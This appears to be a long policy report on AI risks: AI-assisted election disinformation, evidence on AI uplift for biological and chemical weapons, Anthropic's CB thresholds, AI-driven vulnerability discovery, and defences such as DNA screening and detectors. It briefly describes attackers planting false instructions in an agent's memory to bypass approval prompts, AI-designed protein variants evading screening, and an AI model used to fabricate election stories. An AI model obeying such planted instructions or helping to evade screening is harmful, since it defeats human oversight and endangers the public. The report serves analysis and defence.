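The evidence of AI use is clearer for Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025. According to Anthropic, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to help produce articles, and spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the vote. Several outlets repeated the same stories, which made the stories seem independently confirmed. One Telegram post that matched Claude's output got about 2,000 views. Sandu's party kept its majority, but the result does not show how many votes, if any, it lost because of the stories.

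In the 2026 US midterms, most of the visible AI material came from domestic campaigns. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 ads made with AI, most of them sponsored by Republicans. Spending on AI-generated ads had risen from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. One ad showed the Texas Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible, which he had not done.

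Talarico won, as did many other Democrats. Researchers and campaign strategists thought some of the ads were too absurd to believe and may have seemed manipulative. But the Democrats were already ahead in many polls, and an ad can win votes for a candidate who still loses, so their victories do not show that the ads failed.

Foreign operations continued until the end of the campaign. In October, a Russian group that researchers call Storm-1516 made a false accusation against a Democratic Senate candidate, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). A new account with few followers posted two videos that were probably made with AI, and 15 suspected bots shared them. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, which had roughly 857,000 views within a day of first appearing. AI probably helped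 make the video, but the video seems to have needed influencers to find an audience.

The monitoring company Cyabra looked for fake accounts in six races in five states between 31 August and 19 October. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026) reports that Cyabra examined about 274,000 posts and 168,000 accounts, and classified 19,300 of the accounts as fake or coordinated. Roughly one post in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity. Real people ran some of the fake accounts, and Cyabra did not establish who was behind the networks.

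Cyabra also attributed 99.8% of views on X to real users, which suggests that the fake accounts had little overall reach despite how much they wrote. But that total doesn't show where their posts appeared. In Georgia, bots wrote one in four replies to posts by the candidates for governor. A voter who read those replies to gauge public opinion would have seen something like the synthetic consensus that Schroeder and his co-authors fear.

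US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters, but their efforts appeared minimal overall. Reporters found no sign of altered ballot counts or of the expected surge around election day. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts might still be undiscovered, and that the people they targeted might have reasons to keep quiet.

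### Why an effect is hard to prove or rule out

To know whether an influence campaign changed an election, researchers would need to know how people would have voted without it. Comparing people who saw the posts with people who did not can mislead, because platforms tend to show partisan posts to people who already agree with them. Those people might have voted for the candidate the posts supported even if they had never seen them.

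Even a random comparison would need a huge number of people to detect a small effect. A standard formula for comparing the share of two groups that supports a candidate is:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / δ²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p is the share that supports the candidate, and δ is the smallest difference researchers want to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. If half the voters support the candidate, detecting a 2-percentage-point increase from the campaign requires about 9,800 people in each group, and detecting a half-point increase requires about 157,000.

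The hypothetical chatbot campaign in the section on AI conversations reached 20,000 people and changed 200 votes, or 1% of those it reached. A study would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect that effect, nearly twice as many as the campaign reached. The campaign could have decided an extremely close election even if a survey of everyone who talked to the chatbot found no detectable effect. A study that finds no effect, such as the one on Russia's 2016 operation, can therefore rule out a large effect but not every effect that might matter.

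Platforms hold much of the missing information. They could give independent researchers records of which users saw posts from a fake network, when, and whether the posts reached them through the recommendation system or another user. The records would have to include posts that the platform had since deleted. Researchers could combine these records with surveys taken before and after users saw the posts. In the United States they could also use public voter files, which show whether a person voted but not for whom, so an effect on turnout would be easier to study than an effect on people's choices.

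The strongest evidence would come from hiding a known network's posts from a random group of users and comparing that group with everyone else. But the platform would then be knowingly showing covert propaganda to the other users during an election, which is hard to justify. A more acceptable method is to stagger the removal of the posts, so that randomly chosen users stop seeing them a few hours before others do. That gap would probably be too short to measure an effect on votes, but it could show whether the posts change what people say and share.

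Researchers also need data from AI companies to tell whether automation made a difference. Anthropic can see an operation while people are building it but not once the material is online, and a social media company usually sees only what happens after that. If both shared their records of the same operation, researchers could identify which posts an agent had written and published without approval, and compare their reach with that of posts people wrote.

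## Can AI take a biological or chemical weapon from design to a working agent?

Nobody has publicly shown an AI system taking a biological or chemical weapon from design to a working agent. Such a weapon is a physical organism or substance, so AI cannot produce one entirely on a computer. AI is already good at the work that can be done on a computer. It has proposed thousands of toxic molecules and written the genomes of working viruses that infect bacteria, and it outscores most expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the main steps of making a harmless virus than beginners with only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help, and its AI models date from mid-2025.

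### From idea to delivery

In weapons work, an "agent" is the harmful organism or substance, not an AI system. The path to using one has five stages: idea, design, making, testing and delivery.

A group's chance of producing a working agent is the product of its chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has a 90% chance of finding a usable design and a 5% chance of then making the agent. A perfect AI designer would raise the group's overall chance only from 4.5% to 5%, while an AI that made the laboratory work easy could raise it to as much as 90%. Help therefore matters most at the stage where people usually fail.

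Design is probably not the main obstacle for most groups, because many dangerous agents are already known. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with ample money and trained scientists, tried to spread biological agents around Tokyo in the early 1990s, apparently without making anyone ill. Its chemical attack on the city's subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. The cult used known agents in both cases but had difficulty making and delivering them.

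### Designing molecules and genomes

In the best-known design experiment, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, tested how someone might misuse the AI they used to look for new medicines. The program normally steered away from toxic molecules, but they had it look for them instead. Fabio Urbina and his co-authors reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) that it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the program predicted would be even more toxic.

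The company made none of the molecules, so the experiment covered only one of the five stages. A prediction of toxicity can be wrong, and a molecule designed on a computer may be very hard to make or too unstable to store. The experiment offered little to a terrorist, who could already read about chemical weapons that work. A government with its own chemists might gain more from new designs, because it could make and test them.

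In 2025 a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, went further and made what its AI had designed. The team used Evo to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Evo is a *biological design tool*, an AI model trained on biological data that can generate new proteins, genes or genomes. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King et al., 2025) reports that 16 of the roughly 300 designs tested produced working viruses, some of which outgrew the natural virus used as the template.

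The viruses are much stronger evidence of what AI can design than the toxic molecules, because they were made and they worked. But they are still far from a weapon that harms people. Bacteriophages do not infect human cells, and the template was a very small virus that biologists have studied for decades. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, other animals or plants from its training data. People also chose the template, selected the designs and did the laboratory work.

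About 95% of the designs failed, so the team succeeded partly because it could test hundreds of them. This was practical because bacteriophages are safe to handle and grow quickly. Somebody designing a new human disease would need to know how it behaves in people and whether it spreads between them, which tests in cell cultures and animals show only imperfectly. A hacking agent can try again within seconds of a failure, but a weapon designer may wait weeks for a result that reveals little about the effect on people, which makes it harder to improve a bad design.

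General-purpose models have started to do some of the work of specialised design tools. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 46.0% on a test of designing proteins to meet set requirements, compared with 20.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. A computer scored the designs, so the test does not show how many would have worked. Predicting how a molecule behaves is easier than designing a better one. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small and fast model, beat Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of some RNA sequences but struggled to use its predictions to design new ones.

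### Practical advice and the Virology Capabilities Test

Someone who already has a design may still need help when an experiment fails. The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether an AI model can provide that help. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of which include images. For each question, the test taker has to pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten.

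Human experts averaged 22.1% on the test, even though they answered questions in their own fields and could use the internet. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% in early 2025, outperforming 94% of the virologists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites that result as a reason for its own study. By September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached 58%. The test changed slightly between the two models' scores, but the more recent models clearly know more than those of early 2025.

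The test's questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model, therefore treats the test as a measure of risk-relevant virology knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Even when a model can diagnose a failed experiment, a person must still describe the failure to it accurately and carry out the repair.

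Zhang and colleagues studied whether beginners can use such knowledge. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments difficult tasks, from multiple-choice questions to programming problems. The 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds had access to either several AI models or only the internet. The other ten alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The most demanding tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests where the researchers had results from experts, beginners with AI did better than experts without it.

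The comparison with experts somewhat overstates how well the beginners did, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. But the effect is so large that neither problem is likely to account for all of it. Nearly nine in ten participants said the models' safeguards gave them little difficulty.

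In many tests, the AI models alone did better than beginners using them. The beginners evidently asked poor questions or rejected good answers. This is mildly reassuring about beginners today, but the gap would shrink as they learned to use the models or trusted them more. A test of the model alone can therefore overstate what a person would achieve with it, even before any laboratory work begins.

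### What Anthropic's two thresholds mean

AI companies have to judge how much a model could help with weapons before anyone has used the model to make a weapon. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

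CB-2 concerns new weapons, whereas CB-1 concerns more people being able to do what experts already can. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. With such a model, a well-funded team could get from design to delivery without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

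In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 classification is a precaution. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 broadly as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively" put in this category, and it says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model belongs there. A month later it treated even Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1, after running only automated tests. These decisions mean that Anthropic cannot comfortably rule out that the models could significantly help a beginner, which is a weaker finding than having observed such help.

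OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two similar levels. A model is "High" if it gives meaningful help to people with basic training who want to create a known threat, and "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI has treated some of its models as High since July 2025, also as a precaution.

The evidence for CB-1 comes from computer-based tests and planning exercises, none of which involved a beginner working in a laboratory. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, and it scored well over twice the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test.

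For CB-2, Anthropic relied mainly on experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1. They rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search, to 4, for the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, for saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another rated it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

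The experts judged the scenarios they had developed with Mythos 5.1 to be largely feasible. Anthropic's science fellows, who had less relevant expertise, also tried to design a weapon with the model, and reviewers found their plans only marginally feasible. The fellows said they had to use their subject knowledge to get useful answers, which suggests that the model adds to expertise more than it replaces it. The model sometimes offered optimistic plans, made scaling errors and presented guesses as figures, and users without the relevant knowledge tended not to notice.

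Another exercise gives more reason for concern because it shows that trained biologists with AI can work well outside their speciality. Five biologists with doctorates teamed up with specialists in using AI and planned a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams included experts in plant disease and three did not. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts, and the best non-expert team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. However, the exercise was about defence and went no further than a written plan.

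Opus 5.5 had the same main weaknesses as Mythos 5.1. It struggled to produce original ideas, and it sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on papers' abstracts. These weaknesses are reasonable grounds to think it cannot replace a leading specialist, but developers are trying to correct them.

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card called the judgment that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had reworded the threshold shortly before. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older text was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer one requires the model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder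 to meet, because a model could help such a team without being able to replace a leading specialist. Anthropic has restricted access to some of its most capable models' biology skills, even though it judges that they fall short of CB-2.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably does not reach CB-2 but criticises how Anthropic decided this. The decision may rest on fewer than ten experts, including only three for chemical weapons. Those three gave ratings of 3, 3 and 0, so one more rating could have changed the result considerably. The assessment also estimates that in one comparison of biological design skills, people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the model might have done better with a larger budget. Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check of its chemical and biological findings before release,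 although it had arranged one for some other dangers. Anthropic therefore made the final judgment about a model it wants to sell, largely from evidence that outsiders cannot see.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use frontier AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

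Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was harmless. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it and no human help. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

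Four people with AI completed all three, and so did five people without it. The ratio of the two success rates is:

(4 / 77) / (5 / 76) = 5.2% / 6.6% ≈ 0.79

A ratio above 1 would favour AI. This one is below 1, but the numbers are too small for that to mean much. If three more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1.4. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

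The trial had so little power because the work was harder than predicted. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a group of specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. The internet group's success rate was only 6.6%, so a trial of this size could easily have missed a real and worrying benefit from AI. It had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%.

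Hong and her colleagues pooled results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. On the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 85% chance that it is above 1. The estimate favours a modest benefit, but the range includes no benefit, and the researchers chose this analysis after the trial had ended. The AI models probably helped beginners a little, and probably did not triple their chance of success on a typical task. Small gains could in theory multiply from one task to the next, but the same analysis gave an estimate of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with a similarly wide range.

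AI may have helped people start more than it helped them finish. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rate was not quite statistically significant among all participants, but it was among those who attended nearly every session. With months more to work, some of the people who got further might have finished.

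| | Computer tasks | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 beginners | 153 beginners |
| AI models | Mainly from 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Time available | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Main result with AI | 4.16 times as accurate | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without AI |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The two studies used many of the same models, including Claude Opus 4, so differences in the AI cannot explain much of the contrast. Carrying out a procedure takes different skills from knowing how it is done. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because copying a movement is easier than following a description of it. As the weeks passed, the people with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it increasingly believed it would have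 helped them.

This partly supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that practical skill limits weapons work, but one result counts against it. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it alone. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, a failure that has little to do with manual skill. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Better models could remove this obstacle even if they don't improve anyone's manual skill.

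It is hard to say whether the trial overstates or understates the danger. The participants had a ready-made laboratory and a stock of materials, which a covert group would have to acquire without attracting attention. They did each task separately, some in simplified form, and did not have to produce anything harmful or deliver it. But they also worked alone, could not study at home and had only eight weeks, whereas a determined group could share the work and keep trying for years. Many participants also used the AI poorly, and two in five never showed it a picture of their work, although heavier users did no better at growing cells.

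The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies that stood to benefit from a reassuring result, provided part of the funding. But the Forum had no authority over the study's design. The researchers also registered their main outcome in advance and judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to be public. Earlier laboratory studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. This gap matters because Anthropic began applying its stricter safeguards with Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, and has since released much stronger models. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the newer models' usefulness in the laboratory has grown as fast as their test scores.

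### Laboratories with fewer people in them

If machines did the laboratory work, a beginner's lack of skill would matter less. In a *self-driving laboratory*, an AI system chooses an experiment, runs it using robots, reads the result and chooses the next one. The United Nations panel reports that AI agents in self-driving chemistry laboratories have sped up the discovery of materials more than tenfold. That figure seems to come from a 2025 study of inorganic materials, and it is weak evidence about making weapons.

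*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023), by Daniil Boiko and colleagues, describes an early demonstration in which a system built on GPT-4 looked up information, planned some well-known chemical reactions and carried them out with robotic equipment. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger experiment, in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's automated laboratory. Over several rounds, GPT-5 cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. People still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures.

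These systems repeat a well-defined operation many times and learn from a clear result that a machine can easily measure, such as how much of a protein a reaction has produced. Weapons work includes many different operations, some of which nobody has automated, and the results are often harder to interpret. Participants in Hong's trial dealt all day with problems such as empty shelves and contaminated machines, which an AI system cannot fix unless somebody has built a robot for the job.

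Some companies run *cloud laboratories*, where customers send instructions over the internet and never enter the building. The company's staff still maintain the machines and supply the materials, so they can notice a strange order and refuse it. The AI debate rarely considers this human check. It is unclear how reliably staff would refuse such orders, and a hostile government that owned an automated laboratory would have no reason to refuse them.

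A model would also reach OpenAI's Critical level for biology if, connected to the right equipment, it could take a dangerous biological agent through the whole cycle of engineering and production without human intervention. No public experiment comes close to that. For now, someone who wanted an AI to make such a weapon would still have to do much of the physical work or find other people to do it.

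### Nuclear weapons

AI changes the nuclear danger least, because the main barrier to a bomb is material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large industrial facilities that are expensive and hard to hide. Design has long been a smaller obstacle. In the 1960s the US government asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design within three years. An AI system might do the same work faster, but its user would still need the material. A government that already has the material could use AI to improve its weapons, though it would also have its own experts. This may be why Guterres's remarks to the Security Council about AI and nuclear arms concern who decides to launch them rather than who could build them.

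### What the UN panel cannot conclude

In its July 2026 report, the United Nations panel says it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions" about several subjects, including the malicious use of biology and chemistry by non-state groups. It writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying engineered biological agents. But it says the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberately created pandemic are poorly understood.

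The passage cites none of the studies behind its first claim. The computer tests support that claim well, since beginners with AI can now answer questions that used to require years of training. The laboratory trial supports it much less, and no public study has examined deployment. It would be more exact to say that AI has lowered the threshold for knowledge, may have lowered it slightly for laboratory work, and has had an unknown effect on the remaining steps.

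This assessment leaves out governments because the panel is not allowed to examine military uses. A state weapons programme may already have trained staff, equipment and materials, so it would be much less hindered by the obstacles that held back the beginners in Massachusetts. It could also make and test the designs an AI tool produced, as the Stanford team did with its viruses. AI's strongest abilities are therefore likely to be most useful to state programmes, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

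## Can defences and limits on access keep up?

AI can now find software flaws faster than people can repair them, and many organisations are slow to install the repairs. Microsoft (2026) found that attackers typically turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack in less than 24 hours. Organisations typically take 43 days to finish installing a repair. Fake political content can also reach most of its audience before anyone removes it. Defenders have more time to stop a weapon designed with AI, because someone still has to make it. But at the end of 2025, none of the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union required every company that sells synthetic DNA to check its orders.

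### Finding flaws and repairing them

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that they could look for flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners and Anthropic found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw, since repaired, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of the early flaws without human steering.

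Firefox is the clearest success. Mozilla, which makes the browser, repaired 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025. It repaired 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, according to monthly figures reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. Mythos Preview found 271 of the April flaws, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla rated 180 of these "high", meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

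A high rating doesn't mean an attacker could take over someone's computer. Firefox has several layers of protection, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws, and Mozilla doesn't generally check whether that would work. Its records showed AI models repeatedly trying a type of attack that an earlier change to the browser's design had blocked. Good design can therefore stop attacks that rely on flaws nobody has found yet.

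The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic's reply, in effect, is that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos as it had in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. But Mozilla also greatly improved its method between the two searches, and it credits both the model and the method. The comparison shows that AI-assisted searching got much better, but not how much of the gain came from Mythos.

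Open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, have had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them and by 22 May had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which the maintainers had repaired 75. The dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, of which 97 had been repaired. A low early total was to be expected, because many reports were recent and a serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair. But some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not cope with the reports.

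The backlog was still large about five months after the project began. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 possible flaws. Only about a tenth had reached a maintainer, and at that pace, reporting the rest would take nearly four years. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed, while its dashboard showed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the figures. He works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws.

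Many of the waiting flaws may be minor or not real. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, but the maintainers gave only 51.3% such a rating. This makes the backlog less alarming, but someone still has to examine each report to find out which flaws matter. The Record reported that maintainers could not repair flaws in open-source software fast enough, so the company HackerOne paused a programme that paid people for finding them.

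Companies can repair flaws faster when they own the code. Anthropic says its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they could fix their own software without going through volunteers. AI can also check new code before release, as Mozilla plans to do. If most developers did this, attackers would eventually have fewer flaws to find, although much old software would remain in use.

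### Why a repair does not protect everyone

A software patch protects only the people who install it. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may need to test whether an update will break its medical equipment, and a factory may have to stop production to install one. In the meantime, attackers can compare the old and new code, which may reveal the flaw. Microsoft's security testers say "a patch is also a disclosure", and AI makes the comparison faster and more reliable.

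Microsoft's 24-hour figure is the median time from the discovery of a flaw outside a laboratory to a working attack. It does not mean that every organisation with the flaw comes under attack within a day. The time from public disclosure to exploitation is longer, but Microsoft says it has also fallen, to less than ten days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to use, and it added most of the recent ones within a week of disclosure.

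Organisations were already too slow to repair flaws before the surge in AI-assisted discovery. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's annual breach report found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to finish a repair rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that these data predate the surge, so AI-assisted discovery cannot explain the decline. It will probably make the problem worse, because the same staff will have more repairs to install.

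Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that Microsoft expects known but unrepaired flaws to accumulate for several years. It expected about 72,000 new flaws to be publicly recorded in 2026. Well-funded attackers may also stockpile flaws they have found and kept secret, which fast updating cannot repair.

The people left exposed are mainly those who cannot update quickly. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man (2026) lists organisations that delay updates, old systems that are hard to change, and operations that cannot easily stop. According to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises everyone to install updates by default but makes an exception for safety-critical systems. The exception is sensible because a bad update could also harm a patient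 or stop a power plant, but it leaves some of the most important systems among the slowest to repair.

They can reduce the danger in other ways, such as disconnecting old machines from the internet, limiting what each account can reach and watching for intruders. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the UK centre also advises organisations to begin with equipment that faces the internet. This would have helped against a July 2026 extortion attack that the security company Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER. Microsoft describes it as the first documented automated ransomware extortion, and has since seen a small number of similar AI-run intrusions, which consistently began with internet-facing services that had known flaws. People still directed most of the complex intrusions Microsoft observed.

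Software updates do not stop an employee from giving a password to a criminal. Attackers used phishing, or tricking someone with a false message, to get in in 23% of the intrusions that Microsoft investigated in the year to June 2026, up from 7% a year earlier. AI can tailor each message to its recipient and avoid the language mistakes that used to give many fraudsters away. Requiring a physical key or similar device to log in is a better defence against phishing than updating software faster.

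### Responding to an intruder

After an attacker gets in, a defender has to notice and respond before the damage is done. Hugging Face took two days to lock out the agents that attacked it in July, and used an open-weight model to analyse its records of the breach.

AI is well suited to searching thousands of recorded actions for the ones that matter, which would take a person a long time. To stop an attack in progress, a company could also let an AI system disconnect a machine or cancel a password without human approval, but a false alarm could then shut down a service that people need.

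Asking a person to approve an AI agent's actions has its own weaknesses. In Microsoft's tests of AI agents, people sometimes ignored approval prompts, and attackers could sometimes bypass the prompts by planting false instructions in an agent's memory. An organisation that relies on these prompts also needs firm limits on what the agent can access.

### Detecting and removing political fakes

Defences against election interference have to work within hours. The false Russian video about a Senate candidate in October 2026 spread widely within a day. A platform that took two days to confirm the video was fake could still remove it, but by then most of its likely viewers might already have seen it.

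Automatic detection is fast but unreliable. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Compared with older tests, the detectors' scores on a standard measure of accuracy fell by about half for video and by nearly as much for audio and images. Text is even harder to detect. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew its own detector, which had recognised only 26% of AI-written text.

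Even a much better detector would wrongly flag many real posts, because most posts are real. Suppose 1% of a million posts are fake and a detector judges 95% of both real and fake posts correctly. It would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 real posts, so only about one flag in six would be right. A platform that removed everything flagged would silence many real people. If staff checked each flag first, the platform would lose much of the speed that makes automatic detection useful.

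Detecting that AI made a video also does not show whether the video is misleading or who paid for it. Political parties can legally use AI to make advertisements, and people can write false claims without it.

Labelling avoids some guesswork because the AI tool attaches information about a file's origin when it creates the file. This requires every company involved to keep the information and show it to users. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video carrying such information to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice where few would look. People who use an open-weight model can also leave the label out.

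A visible AI label may not make a message much less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans messages on public policy and told some participants that AI had written them. Most of those participants believed the label, but the messages were about as persuasive with it as without it. This is unsurprising if, as in the chatbot experiments, people respond mainly to the facts and arguments. A label is likely to be more useful on a fabricated recording, whose effect depends on people believing that the event happened.

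Removing accounts works better against a network than against one convincing fake, because investigators can look for accounts that post together, share equipment or praise one another. A removed account also loses followers that took time to gain. But operators can return. Meta first exposed the Russian campaign Doppelganger in 2022, and it was still active two years later, when the US Justice Department seized 32 of its web addresses. AI makes replacement accounts cheaper, and agents that vary their behaviour would be harder to link.

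Platforms can make it harder for users they have removed to return by checking accounts more carefully and limiting how fast new ones can spread content. Strict identity checks would also hurt dissidents and others with good reasons to remain anonymous. Election officials can publish accurate information quickly through channels voters already trust, which does not require detecting AI. This can correct a false voting date, but it is less useful against a false impression of what other people think.

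### Screening DNA orders

A person who designs a dangerous protein or virus on a computer usually has to get its DNA before making it. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, so those companies have a chance to stop a weapon. Screening software compares each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a close match, an expert examines the order and may ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

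AI design tools threaten this system because they can produce a protein that may work like a known one but has a different sequence. In a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI tools to create more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and checked them with four screening programs. The programs missed many of the variants.

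Before publishing, the researchers alerted the software's developers and helped them write improvements. The improved programs caught on average 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. They missed the other 3%, and future design tools may increase that share. But the study took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been harmful. Anyone trying to make one would also have to complete the laboratory work that stopped most of the beginners in the 2025 trial.

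The process took about two years from the project's start in 2023. That is slow for a software fix, but the defenders found the gap before any known attacker used it. They also had to persuade only a small group of developers, whereas a software company may have to wait for millions of users to update. Companies that did not use the improved programs remained unprotected.

Screening works only at the companies that do it. Members of the main industry group, usually said to make up about 80% of the world market, screen voluntarily. Legal requirements were weak at the end of 2025. A 2024 US framework applied to buyers with federal research money, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, a deadline the government missed. UK guidance was voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU.

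A legal requirement to screen DNA orders would be useful even if AI progress stopped, since it would also catch people using old designs. It would do much less to stop a government with its own DNA equipment, or anyone making a chemical weapon, which needs no DNA. Controls on dangerous chemicals already exist, but new toxic molecules may require ingredients that are not yet controlled.

### Safeguards on closed models

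A company that runs its own model can refuse harmful requests, filter what goes in and out, check who its customers are and close their accounts. It can also change these safeguards at any time, an advantage that a DNA company or a hospital lacks. If the company discovers a new kind of misuse, it may be able to block it for every user the same day.

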